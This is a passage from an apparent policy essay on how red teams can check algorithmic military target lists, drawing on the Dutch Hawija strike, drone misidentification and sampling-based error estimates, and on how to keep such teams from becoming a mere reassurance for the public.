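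Repeated errors may mean that a signature is faulty. Kwik imagines drones that mistake civilians for fighters because of a clothing pattern seen from one angle. Each platoon sees one apparent accident, and no one can tell that the drones keep making the same mistake until the reports are combined. A commander who told the drones' operators to watch for distinctive clothing would be guessing at the cause. Kwik would restrict the drones' use around all local civilians until engineers had found the cause.

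The same caution should apply to a scored list. Suppose a signature flags 400 names, and the team checks 40 of them at random and finds that 12 are wrong, including five paramedics. Removing every paramedic would not be enough, because it would leave the other seven errors unexplained. At the same rate, about 108 of the 360 unchecked names would be wrong. The command should suspend the signature and stop acting on all 360 until the team understands what is causing the errors.

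Commands should also compare the entries the team cleared with what investigators find after the strikes. But Kwik, drawing on research by Hathaway and Khan, writes that most American assessments focus on whether the attack achieved its objective and seldom account for civilian harm. An assessor who knew only that aircraft had destroyed a "barracks" would record the strike on the clinic as a success. Assessors therefore need to report what the building was as well as how badly it was damaged.

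The Dutch handling of Hawija shows how such information can get lost. The detachment's report after the attack omitted the suspicion that civilians had died, and Karlshoej-Pedersen and colleagues say this omission prevented a Dutch investigation procedure from starting. The Dutch Ministry of Defence later told the Sorgdrager commission that video filmed the next morning no longer existed, but it had been in the mission's archive all along. The ministry reports that a second commission found no evidence that anyone had deliberately withheld it.

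Some evidence suggests that learning from mistakes works. Karlshoej-Pedersen and colleagues report that US forces in Afghanistan and Iraq reduced civilian casualties by investigating incidents and changing their training and procedures, with no apparent harm to the mission or increase in their own casualties. Lewis led much of the original analysis, so he is partly assessing his own work. The evidence also comes from counterinsurgency, where forces had more time to learn between strikes than they would in a war like the one with Iran.

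But collecting reports is not enough. In the later campaign against Islamic State, the US military still had a cell that tracked civilian harm, but commanders did not adjust their operations when the harm increased. A red team's findings could be ignored too if nobody has to act on them.

### Could a weak team do more harm than good?

An army could appoint a red team, ignore it, and assure the public that independent experts had challenged its targets. The Dutch case shows that this worry is reasonable. Ministers repeatedly cited careful procedures and the red card holder when they reassured parliament about the risk to civilians. In 2020 the defence minister wrote that the red card holder had consulted a lawyer before approving the Hawija strike. The commission found that this consultation never happened, so the government had defended the strike partly by citing a legal check that was not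 carried out.

A weak team does harm if it leads commanders to approve targets they would otherwise have checked or refused, as the Lavender sample may have done.

A team with no power to stop a strike can still be useful. Some commanders will listen to good evidence, and a written objection makes it harder for the others to claim ignorance. Abolishing the team would remove those benefits and would not correct any errors in the target list.

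A command could help outsiders judge whether its team is useful by publishing how many entries the team reviewed, how many objections it raised, and how many of them commanders accepted. Publishing these totals would reveal nothing about individual targets.

The totals would still need interpretation. If commanders accepted only three of 200 objections, they might be ignoring the team, or the objections might be poor. An inspector with access to the files could find out which by reviewing a random sample of 40 rejected objections. If the inspector agreed with the team on 30 of them, that would be strong evidence that commanders were rejecting sound objections.

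The team also needs some control over how others use its name. It should be able to take a serious dispute to the inspector, and to refuse to mark an entry "reviewed" if it lacked the time or evidence to challenge the entry properly.
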